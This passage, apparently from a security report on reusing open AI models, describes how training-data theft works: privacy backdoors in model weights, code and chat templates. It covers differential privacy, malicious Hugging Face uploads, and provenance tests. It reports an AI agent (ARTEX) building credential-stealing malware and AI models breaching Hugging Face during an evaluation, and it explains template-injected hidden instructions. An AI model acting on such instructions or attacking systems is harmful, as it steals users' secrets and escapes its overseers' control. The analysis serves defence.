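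The answer happens to be right with probability about 1/C, in which case g is negative and the neuron opens further and keeps mixing inputs. An attacker with k well-adjusted neurons should therefore capture about k · (1 − 1/C) examples. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives 1 − 1/C as the chance of failure, but the derivation and the capture formula both require 1/C.) With 60 such neurons, the attacker would capture about 59 pictures from a reuser sorting them into 100 classes, and about 40 from the plant nursery in the first example, which has three leaf diseases.

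The attacker also has to decide how easily each neuron fires. Let p be the share of training examples that activate it, D the number of examples and B the number in a batch, the group that training processes in one step. The condition is

1/D < p ≪ 1/B

If p is below 1/D, the neuron will probably never fire. If p is close to 1/B, two examples in the same batch will often activate the neuron together and blend. In one of Feng and Tramèr's experiments, D was 10,000, B was 64 and p was 0.001, which is well above 1/D (0.0001) and well below 1/B (about 0.016). About ten examples could activate each neuron, and when one did, the chance that another was in the same batch was a few percent.

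### Recovered pictures and questions

That experiment used a small three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, with 64 of the 256 neurons in each hidden layer set aside for the backdoor. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals.

Transformers, the networks behind most current base models, are harder to tamper with. They split images into patches and sentences into tokens, so a simple trap would catch one word from each of many sentences. Feng and Tramèr added two signals inside the network, one marking each token's position and the other averaging the whole input to give all its tokens a shared identifier. A family of neurons can then fire together for every token of one input. The attackers also had to carry the neurons' signals through the remaining layers without harming the model's performance on its normal tasks.

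With these additions, the attack recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from a vision transformer fine-tuned on Caltech 101. From a BERT model fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 types, it recovered nearly perfect sentences, including one asking how the date of Easter Sunday is determined. The recovered text of short questions sometimes ended in stray words, because neurons unused in the first capture later captured parts of other questions.

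The attack considerably reduced the model's accuracy. To make room for the backdoor, the attackers kept only 8 of the vision transformer's 12 blocks and 448 of its 768 features. On Caltech 101, the unmodified model reached 95.0% accuracy, the smaller model without a backdoor 91.3%, and the backdoored model 82.6%. Someone who tried several base models would probably have chosen another. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could start from a larger model to make up for the lost accuracy, but they did not test this.

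The researchers' other choices also favoured the attack. In the transformers, a neuron that fails to switch off can ruin the whole model, so the experiments mostly used fewer groups of traps than classes, and the reported results come from runs in which the model still worked. The nursery, with its three classes, would therefore be a poor target unless it downloaded a complete classifier whose last layer the attacker had also set. The researchers also used the fine-tuning data itself to choose the firing thresholds. A real attacker would not have that data, so they set the thresholds loosely to imitate an attacker with only similar data.

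The attack also requires the reuser to fine-tune the whole model. If the reuser freezes the layer with the traps and trains a LoRA adapter, the traps cannot store anything. Feng and Tramèr left adapters to later work. They also assumed plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common alternative, rescales the change to each weight separately, which should distort the ratio between weights and bias.

Finally, the attacker needs the finished weights, which it has only if the reuser publishes or sells them. Without the weights, Feng and Tramèr could still extract a picture from the small network in under 10,000 queries, by finding the exact input values at which a trap neuron activates. They did not do this for a transformer.

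### Stealing data through queries alone

Most companies that fine-tune a model on private data keep the weights and offer only access to the model. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assumed this weaker position for the attacker in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title. Their result is also weaker, because the backdoor makes membership inference more accurate for records the attacker already holds but doesn't recover any training data.

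For image models, the supplier trains the base model to do unusually badly on these target records. If the reuser's data include one of them, fine-tuning sharply reduces the model's loss on it, while the loss on absent targets stays high. For language models, it worked better to make the base model memorise every target. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of the targets in the reuser's data, while it gradually forgets the others. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

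| Fine-tuning data | Model | Honest base | Tampered base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Invented personal details | GPT-Neo | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Personal details from a public dataset | GPT-Neo | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Medical records (MIMIC-IV) | GPT-Neo | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Unlike Feng and Tramèr's backdoor, this one barely affected the derived model, which scored 74.8% on ImageNet instead of 75.0%. The language results are less alarming than they look, because GPT-Neo here had only 125 million parameters and, in at least one test, each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data.

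Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that queries can also be enough to extract fine-tuning data from larger language models. Before release, the supplier trains the model to answer a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After the reuser fine-tunes the model on new questions, it answers the same instruction by repeating questions from the new data.

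In tests on Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. When the attacker already knew the questions' opening words, the figure reached 94.9%. The released models did as well as clean ones on general tests. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the same instruction recovered 39.6% of the questions with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

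This attack works because many training programs train the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Several popular ones do so by default. Someone who reuses a model and trains it only on the answers should remove most of what the attack depends on. This precaution is simpler than any that Zhang and colleagues report testing. More passes over the training data made the leak worse. The attack is harder because the model also invents plausible questions, and nothing marks the real ones.

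### Theft through the supplier's code

Random strings such as passwords and access keys are harder to steal this way because they have no typical opening word and may appear only once in thousands of documents. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, put the attack in the code that comes with a model instead of in its weights. Many models with unusual designs need such code to run, and Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required permission to execute it.

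This code does nothing suspicious outside the model, unlike a malicious file that attacks the computer on loading. During fine-tuning, it searches the reuser's data for strings that look like secrets, adds a hidden training task that makes the model memorise them, and leaves that task out of the reported loss. The secrets can still leak if the reuser trains on a computer with no internet connection, because they come out later in the finished model's answers. Each memorised secret has a short check code attached, so the attacker can distinguish real secrets from false ones generated by the model.

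Under ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the attacker recovered 98.4% of the secrets from a programming dataset, 100% from medical questions and 99.1% from company emails. Performance on the intended task fell by at most 3%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of these secrets. Four code scanners raised no alert, and two AI models failed to identify the theft in 30 reviews of the code.

The secrets were artificial, and the researchers had added them at a density based on real emails. When they nearly doubled that density, recovery from a 3-billion-parameter model fell to about 67%, because the model had more separate strings to memorise. As evidence that real datasets contain such material, Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

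### What differential privacy limits

These attacks differ in method, but all of them need individual records to have a noticeable effect on the model. Differential privacy limits that effect directly. Imagine training twice, once with a certain record and once without it. For any set E of possible models, the guarantee is

P(model in E, with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(model in E, without the record) + δ

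Here δ is a very small allowance, often 0.00001. A smaller ε means that the two cases are harder to tell apart. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, and it gives a simple ceiling for membership inference:

detection rate ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker can detect at most 1.7% of the training records when ε is 0.5, 2.7% when it is 1, about 20% when it is 3 and 55% when it is 4. When ε is 8, e^ε is almost 3,000 and the guaranteed limit rises to nearly 100%.

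The standard training method is DP-SGD. It differs from ordinary training in how it handles each batch:

1. It picks each record for the batch at random, with a fixed probability.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any that is longer than a cap c.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise to every weight's total, and updates the model.

Many developers have chosen a large ε because they believed real leakage was far below the bound it sets. Abascal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supported this belief, in which LiRA did no better than guessing against models trained with ε = 8. The proof behind DP-SGD assumes a worst case, in which a record's whole gradient falls on weights that no other record affects and the attacker sees every step. In an ordinary model, a record's effect is spread over many weights and mixed with the effects of other records.

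A dishonest supplier can create most of that worst case. Feng and Tramèr built a base model in which one neuron responds only to a chosen record, and so strongly that nearly all of that record's gradient falls on the neuron's connections. Other records don't affect those connections, so only the noise and the chosen record's gradient, if that record is present, can change them. The attacker queries the model on the chosen record before and after fine-tuning and compares the outputs.

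In one experiment, each record had a 1% chance of entering each of 2,700 batches. If the chosen record was in the data, it pushed the connections in the same direction about 27 times, by up to c each time. The accumulated noise had a standard deviation of about 52c. The push is hard to detect against this noise, but it is close to the most that the guarantee for these settings (ε = 3) permits. Feng and Tramèr retrained the last layer of a small image network and calculated the leakage to an attacker who sees only the finished model. The table compares that leakage with the guaranteed ε.

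| Guaranteed ε | Calculated leakage, as an ε | Passes through the data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 36.4% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 27 | 42.0% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 69 | 42.7% |
| 8 | 5.8 | 156 | 42.1% |

The paper describes the guarantee as nearly tight, which is fair for the smaller values of ε. But the odds depend exponentially on ε, so the gap between 5.8 and 8 is a factor of nine in the odds. Even at ε = 5.8, an attacker can distinguish people in the data from people outside it with high confidence, so a reuser who does not trust the supplier cannot assume that a loose guarantee is safer than it looks.

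Even a loose DP-SGD setting protects well against the theft of whole images. Suppose a trap neuron captures an image of 3,072 values, with the gradient cap and the noise both set to 1, as in this experiment. The capped gradient averages less than 0.02 per value, and noise fifty times as large hides it. Whether an image was in the training data leaks more easily, because it is a single yes-or-no fact and the attacker can combine all the evidence for it.

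### The cost and the gaps

A smaller ε requires more noise or fewer training steps, and usually lowers accuracy. In Feng and Tramèr's table, lowering ε from 8 to 3 did not reduce accuracy, but lowering it from 3 to 1 reduced accuracy by almost six percentage points. The loss was greater for language models. With ε = 4, Li and colleagues reduced the theft of secrets to zero, but the model lost more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that differential privacy reduced the leak but made the model substantially less useful. The loss will be greatest for a reuser with little data, because there are fewer real examples to offset the noise.

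The guarantee also covers only training done with differential privacy. When Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with differential privacy at ε = 0.5, their attack still detected 10.7% of the supplier's records at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 16.1% without it. This does not violate the guarantee, which never covered the supplier's records. For people whose records were in both datasets, the reuser's guarantee appears to limit the detection rate to 1.7%, but the measured rate was 8.5% because the base model had already trained on their records without noise. A reuser who does not know what the base model trained on cannot tell its customers which of these figures applies to them.

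Differential privacy also depends on the software that implements it. Li and colleagues point out that malicious model code could detect the noise-adding step during fine-tuning and switch it off, so the reuser would have no protection despite the stated ε.

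## Malicious model files on Hugging Face in November 2026

Nearly all of the attacks described so far were experiments by researchers on models they controlled. In late November 2026, two reports described real attackers using Hugging Face. As far as anyone knows, neither attacker planted anything in a model's weights. A model download also contains settings, text-formatting instructions and sometimes program code, and an attacker can tamper with these without training anything.

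Düzgün, of the security project Malspark, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones. By the next day they had 2,428 downloads in total. All five offered language models in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so it found about one malicious repository for every 45,000 GGUF repositories scanned.

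### Two hiding places in one file

A GGUF file begins with a header and descriptive data, followed by the weights in blocks called tensors. The header records where each tensor starts and ends, and the programs that run the model read only those parts of the file. If an attacker adds something after the last tensor, the model loads without an error and gives the same answers as before. In two models, an account called Mir2k stored a Windows program there that steals passwords and lets the attacker control the computer.

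Comparing a file's actual size with the size its header implies can expose such an addition. Suppose the header puts the end of the last tensor at byte 5,000,000,000, but the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long. The remaining 11.47 million bytes, about the size of Mir2k's program, belong to no tensor. Antivirus software can easily miss them. In one file, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. In the other, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing. The loader for Safetensors, a rival format, rejects any file with leftover bytes.

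The malware could not start by itself, so Mir2k used the model file's chat template to get users to start it. A chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, for example by marking which words came from the user. It can also add text that never appears in the chat window. Mir2k's templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack the malware from the model file and start it.

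Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with ordinary templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but the files already contained the malware, without the instruction that activates it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) therefore advises teams to record the exact version they have checked, distribute only that one and check every update. This guards against later changes, but teams that did this with Mir2k's first versions would still have kept the dormant malware.

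The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and contained identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. KIberblick points out that the attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

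All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or similar models, meaning models with their safety restrictions removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 such models in July. They often come from someone other than the original developer, so a user has to trust a second, usually unknown, party.

### Downloads and victims

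The title of Düzgün's report mentions "2400+ Victims", but the report notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. It concludes that at most 2,428 users were affected. The number could be higher, because a company can download a file once and copy it to many computers. KIberblick also found 173 downloads of a copy of the timdedid model on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

The number of infected computers could still be far lower. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's models and 482 to timdedid's. Some of the 1,946 may date from before the templates changed. The remaining users would have been infected only if they ran the suspicious line themselves on Windows. Nobody has published a count of infections, and the download figures don't rule out zero.

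The five repositories were still online on 27 November. When KIberblick queried the site on 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all of them. The company does not appear to have commented publicly. Disabling a repository does not delete the copies people already have, and the Ollama copy was still available that day.

### A backdoor made of text

A poisoned template can do everything a backdoor in the weights can do, and it requires far less work. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then measured how well it works. Let m be the conversation, T the original template, τ the trigger and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ produces

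T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The model therefore receives the same text as it would from the original template unless the trigger is present. When it is, the template puts the attacker's instruction first, before any from the company that runs the model.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models in four programs for running them. When the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. When it was to include a web address of the attacker's choice, they did so more than 80% of the time. Performance on inputs without the trigger did not measurably change. In 3,868 test runs with agents, the altered templates also took control of the agents' tools and got past every defence in the two test suites. Those defences examine text from users and outside documents, but the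 template adds its instruction afterwards.

The researchers also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and these passed all of the site's automated scans. Most scanners check for code that could attack the computer, but the templates in these files contain only ordinary template commands and a few sentences addressed to the model.

A backdoor in a template is much easier to find than one in the weights. The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, but the lines are readable and always do the same thing. In April 2026, Hugging Face had 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates, so reviewers could feasibly read each template once and compare new uploads with the approved versions. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, the obstacle is that people do not yet treat templates as code that affects security. An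 inspection also has to cover the downloaded file, because Pillar Security had found that a repository's web page can show a clean template while the download contains a different one.

Clean fine-tuning weakened many of the backdoors in the coding agents described earlier, but it does nothing against this attack because it changes only the weights, and the template is separate from them. Models in other formats usually keep the template in its own file. Anyone who copies that file along with the base model passes the backdoor on to the derived model, however thoroughly they retrain it.

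More than five poisoned templates have probably appeared on Hugging Face. *Canary*, an undated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24. The audit probably took place earlier, when there were fewer such models, and it counts any template that secretly changes what a model says, including those that only suppress content.

### A credential stealer published by an AI agent

The security company JFrog described the other November case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a retrained Llama model. The files contained only code, with no real weights. When a computer loaded the files, the code collected passwords and access keys from it and sent them to a Hugging Face repository.

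Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and sent off that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from this material, with high confidence, that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

The fake model could run its code in several ways. Its settings file pointed to the attacker's Python programs, which run if the user has allowed "remote code", meaning code supplied with the model. Two weight files in an unsafe format called pickle contained the same code. The chat template was written to escape the software that processes it and run commands directly, a cruder use of templates than the one Fogel and colleagues studied. Current versions of two standard libraries block the pickle files and the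 template by default, but some servers process templates without that protection.

Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model. It had no weight files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code searched for the storage folders and databases of what looked like one company's model-serving system. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

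Because the code sent the stolen data to Hugging Face, a company firewall that allows model downloads might have let the data through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from the site but not upload to it.

### What the usual checks miss

A malicious model can contain code that runs when someone loads it, text that steers the model during use, or harmful behaviour trained into its weights. Each common precaution protects against only some of these threats.

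| Precaution | Code that runs on loading | Text that steers the model | Behaviour in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using safetensors | Keeps code out of the weight file, but not out of other files | No protection | No protection |
| Pickle scanning | Finds many known tricks in pickle files | No protection | No protection |
| Refusing remote code | Blocks programs supplied with the model, but not pickle code | No protection | No protection |
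| Reading the template | Can reveal an attempt to run commands through it | Finds hidden instructions | No protection |

The file in Mir2k's attack contained a program, but starting it required both text and a person, so the attack does not fit neatly into any column.

Pickle is the oldest of these problems. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so loading the file runs whatever its author wrote. Safetensors and GGUF store weights as plain data, but many developers still use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

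Hugging Face checks such files by listing the functions they import and highlighting suspicious ones. Its *Pickle Scanning* warns that this is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user. The number of warnings makes that judgement hard. Of the 8,859 recent files with a scan result, about a third were labelled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues judged all 21 "unsafe" files to be harmless. In their test, PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25.1% of 706 harmless files. These were the 21 files and 685 that had no scan result on the site, so the rate for pickle files in general may differ.

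Scanners also miss real attacks. In September 2025, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reported that Trail of Bits researchers had uploaded a malicious test file without setting off an alert. Six months later, a fake Qwen2 model that gave an attacker remote access to a user's computer stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not finished. Qin and colleagues' own scanner follows what each instruction would do instead of judging functions by name. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but the malicious files represented attacks they already knew about.

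The alternative to scanning is a restricted loader, which runs only instructions on an approved list. This is safer, but it rejects harmless models with unusual parts. One such loader, PickleBall, refused 51 of 252 harmless models. Refusing remote code has a similar drawback because many leading models need it, as Li and colleagues found.

Hugging Face also runs a general antivirus scan. Its *Malware Scanning* says that the scan covers every file each time someone changes a repository, but KIberblick reports that the documentation limits it to files under 2 GB. If the limit applies, the scan skips many language models. One of Mir2k's files was a model with nine billion weights, which takes up 4.5 GB at four bits per weight. Neither the antivirus scan nor the pickle scanners flagged the five repositories while they were online.

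### Flagged models in other people's software

Even an accurate warning helps only if developers act on it. Nguyen and colleagues followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged by January 2026, mostly for problems that a file scan can detect. GitHub projects referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%), in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 repositories. The flagged models had also reached 185 software packages and more than 1,200 public applications, and 419 other models were fine-tuned from them.

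These figures measure exposure rather than harm, because a program may mention a model without loading it, and a flagged model may not be malicious. ModelScan, the open-source version of the scanner behind the database, flagged all 21 files that Qin and colleagues judged harmless.

The count of 419 derived models is almost certainly too low, because it relies on the tag that names a base model, which most models on Hugging Face lack. Not all of these derived models contain the attacker's code. If a reuser loads a malicious pickle file, fine-tunes the model and saves the result in safetensors, the new weight file does not include it. But by then the code has run on the reuser's computer, where it could have stolen passwords or altered the new model.

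### Names that mislead

Many developers trust familiar publishers instead of inspecting files, so attackers copy publishers' names. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) identified a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its description was nearly identical to the real one, but a program in the repository installed password-stealing software on Windows. The repository was among the site's top trending and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Claw Times reports that most of the 667 accounts that "liked" it appeared to be automatically generated, and that the download count may also have been inflated.

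An impostor can target a publisher's own staff too. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered a company's name as an organisation on the site. Employees found it, assumed it was official and joined. If they had uploaded private models there, the researcher could have accessed them.

If a publisher deletes its account and somebody else can register the same name, programs that download models by name may start fetching the new owner's files. Comparing the download's checksum with one recorded earlier would reveal the change.

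### The break-in at Hugging Face

These precautions about names would fail if attackers broke into the hub itself and replaced a trusted publisher's files. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system entered part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company also found no evidence of tampering in its wider software supply chain.

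On 21 July, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the break-in during a test of their hacking abilities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports. The break-in therefore had no known connection with the malicious uploads in November, which required only ordinary accounts.

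## Deciding who made a model: derivation tests, watermarks and false claims

On 29 May 2024, three developers, including the Stanford undergraduates Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about pictures. Caixin Global (2024) reports that four days later a GitHub user pointed out that its structure and configuration file matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest had released in May. Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June and, according to Peng in the South China Morning Post, admitted that their architecture was "very similar". Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) adds that they admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. They said that the third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code and that they had not known of the earlier work.

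A similar architecture doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights. The evidence of copying came from a test of rare knowledge, in which Llama 3-V and MiniCPM read 1,000 pictures of ancient Chinese writing on bamboo slips. BestHub, which gives the figures second-hand, reports that they agreed on 87% of the pictures, far more than any other pair of models. Llama 3-V misread 236 pictures and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. Independent errors would have overlapped on about 46 pictures (0.236 × 0.194 × 1,000). Some characters are hard for any model, so even unrelated models would share more than 46 errors, but 182 is difficult to explain without copying.

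Huawei has denied a similar accusation. At the end of June 2025 it released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", meaning a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, using the smaller model's weights to make a larger one and training it further. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

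Pangu's published code also contained a Qwen copyright notice. zhangxinyue (2025), in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, quotes Huawei as saying that it follows open-source licences and marks copyright clearly. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. HonestAGI's repository soon disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute.

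### Four claims that disputes confuse

HonestAGI went from a statistical resemblance to accusations of copyright violation and false statements about Huawei's investment in training. These accusations need different evidence. If A is the older model and B the newer one, a dispute may involve any of four claims:

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| B is derived from A | Traces of A's weights in B, or records of B's training |
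| B's maker copied A without a licence | Derivation, and a breach of the terms on which A was released |
| A's maker owns B | A legal right that covers A and extends to B |
| B's maker trained it on A's outputs | Records of queries to A, or similar answers that other causes cannot explain |

Deriving one model from another is not in itself an offence. The licence determines whether a product such as Composer 2, which Anysphere built from Kimi, needs permission or a credit.

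Training on another model's outputs, often called distillation, leaves no trace of the older model's weights in the newer one, so a test that examines weights will miss it. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares outputs instead, so it also applies to models that share no weights. But similar outputs do not prove that one model was derived from another. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, cite research showing that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

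Even the term "derived from" is imprecise. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started training from the same random weights, although neither was built from the other. They count two models as unrelated if they were trained on identical data but started from different random weights.

### Comparing a suspect with unrelated models

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this case, which needs only the suspect's answers. To decide whether a suspect derives from a candidate parent, the tester follows these steps:

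1. Choose T short random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. Send the prompts to the suspect and the candidate parent, and record the first token that each produces. Let μ be the share of prompts on which they agree.
3. Do the same with several control models, which do similar work but cannot be the suspect's parent. This gives a rate of agreement μᵢ for each control.
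4. For each control, test whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than chance would explain.
5. Conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate only if the candidate beats every control.

The fourth step uses a standard comparison of two proportions. If p is the average of μ and μᵢ, then

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 350. Then z is 3.2, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. If the suspect agrees with the candidate on only 380 prompts, z is 1.4 and the probability is about 8%, above the usual limit of 5%. Because the tester makes one comparison per control, most comparisons have to meet a stricter limit. With ten controls, the comparison with the lowest probability has to meet a limit of 0.5%, and only the one with the highest may use the full 5%.

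Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the derivations the test reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of all real derivations (its recall).

Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In the example, the difference between 380 and 350 matches is too small to pass the test with 1,000 prompts, but the same rates over 3,000 prompts give a z of 2.4, which passes. The extra similarity is then unlikely to be chance, but it may come from similar training data instead of a common ancestor.

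The choice of controls matters even more. Two independently built medical models may give similar answers because they share a speciality, and a tester who used only general-purpose controls would mistake the similarity for derivation. In the more varied of the two test collections, precision fell below 10% when the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls. They also assumed that the suspect model's maker was not trying to evade the test.

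### What the weights can show

If the suspect model's weights are public, a tester can look for the parent's weights in them. Yoon and colleagues' test of Pangu used only four numbers from each transformer layer, the standard deviations of the weights in its four attention matrices. These matrices help determine how tokens influence each other, and the standard deviation measures how widely a matrix's weights spread around their average. Plotting each matrix's standard deviation across the layers gives four curves, and the researchers measured how closely each one followed the corresponding curve in another model.

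The four correlations for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a high score was not unique to the disputed pair.

Several results support the method. The curves barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned a Llama model, and they stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled one of its own models. Zhang and Goldstein report that the measure detected 99.2% of derived models, with a 1% false-positive rate, on LeaFBench, a collection of model pairs with documented relationships.

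In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) scored pairs of independently trained models and pairs of different-sized models from the same series. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably, even around 0.92, although the scores were rescaled and so may not correspond exactly to Yoon and colleagues'. Similar design and training can apparently produce a high correlation even when neither model was made from the other, so the published correlation makes derivation plausible but does not prove it.

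Chen and colleagues propose a measure that separated the groups better in tests on more than 110 pairs. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix and compares the resulting curves. When a matrix's weights average close to zero, as they usually do, this value is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which does not affect a correlation. Most of the improvement probably comes from including the feed-forward matrices, the other main part of each layer. Yoon and colleagues also found close similarity between Pangu's and Qwen's feed-forward matrices, so the case against Huawei does not depend on the attention matrices alone.

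Zhang and Goldstein's own method uses much more information. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of d numbers. In a derived model, the 17th number in each list still plays roughly the role it played in the parent, while in an independent model the two have no connection. The method finds the rotation that best maps one model's lists onto the other's, then adds up the diagonal of the rotation matrix to get a score t. A perfect copy scores d. The method also allows for a copyist who has shuffled the d positions, which need not change the model's behaviour. The estimated probability that unrelated models would match this well is

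p = d! · exp(−t² / 2)

where d! is the number of ways to order the positions. If d is 1,000, any score below about 109 means nothing, because one of the many orderings could fit that well by luck. A score of 200, only a fifth of the maximum, already gives a probability with more than 6,000 zeros after the decimal point. The method made no errors on LeaFBench, and it can compare models that split text into tokens differently. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes could still hide a copy from it.

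### Reading a model without downloading it

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make such checks routine. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model over the internet, which takes about two minutes, and compares the sample with a database of 37 base models. It combines Yoon and colleagues' curves with three other measures, including a direct comparison of weights at the same positions. On the direct comparison, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 out of 1 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

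In the main test, modelDNA identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. The derived models included fine-tunes, models given long additional training, and a merge. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who copies a model can defeat three of the four measures by rotating or shuffling its weights.

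The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge. In the 60/40 merge described earlier, parents with weights of 0.50 and 0.30 produced a weight of 0.42. Solving 0.42 = a × 0.50 + (1 − a) × 0.30 gives a = 0.6. Real merges are less exact, so modelDNA fits the proportions to about half a million sampled weights. For a model called Monarch-7B, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, compared with 36%, 34% and 30% in the published recipe. The user has to supply the list of possible parents. In one trial where the list omitted the true parent, the calculation gave a grandparent a 44% share.

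### Shared mistakes and planted habits

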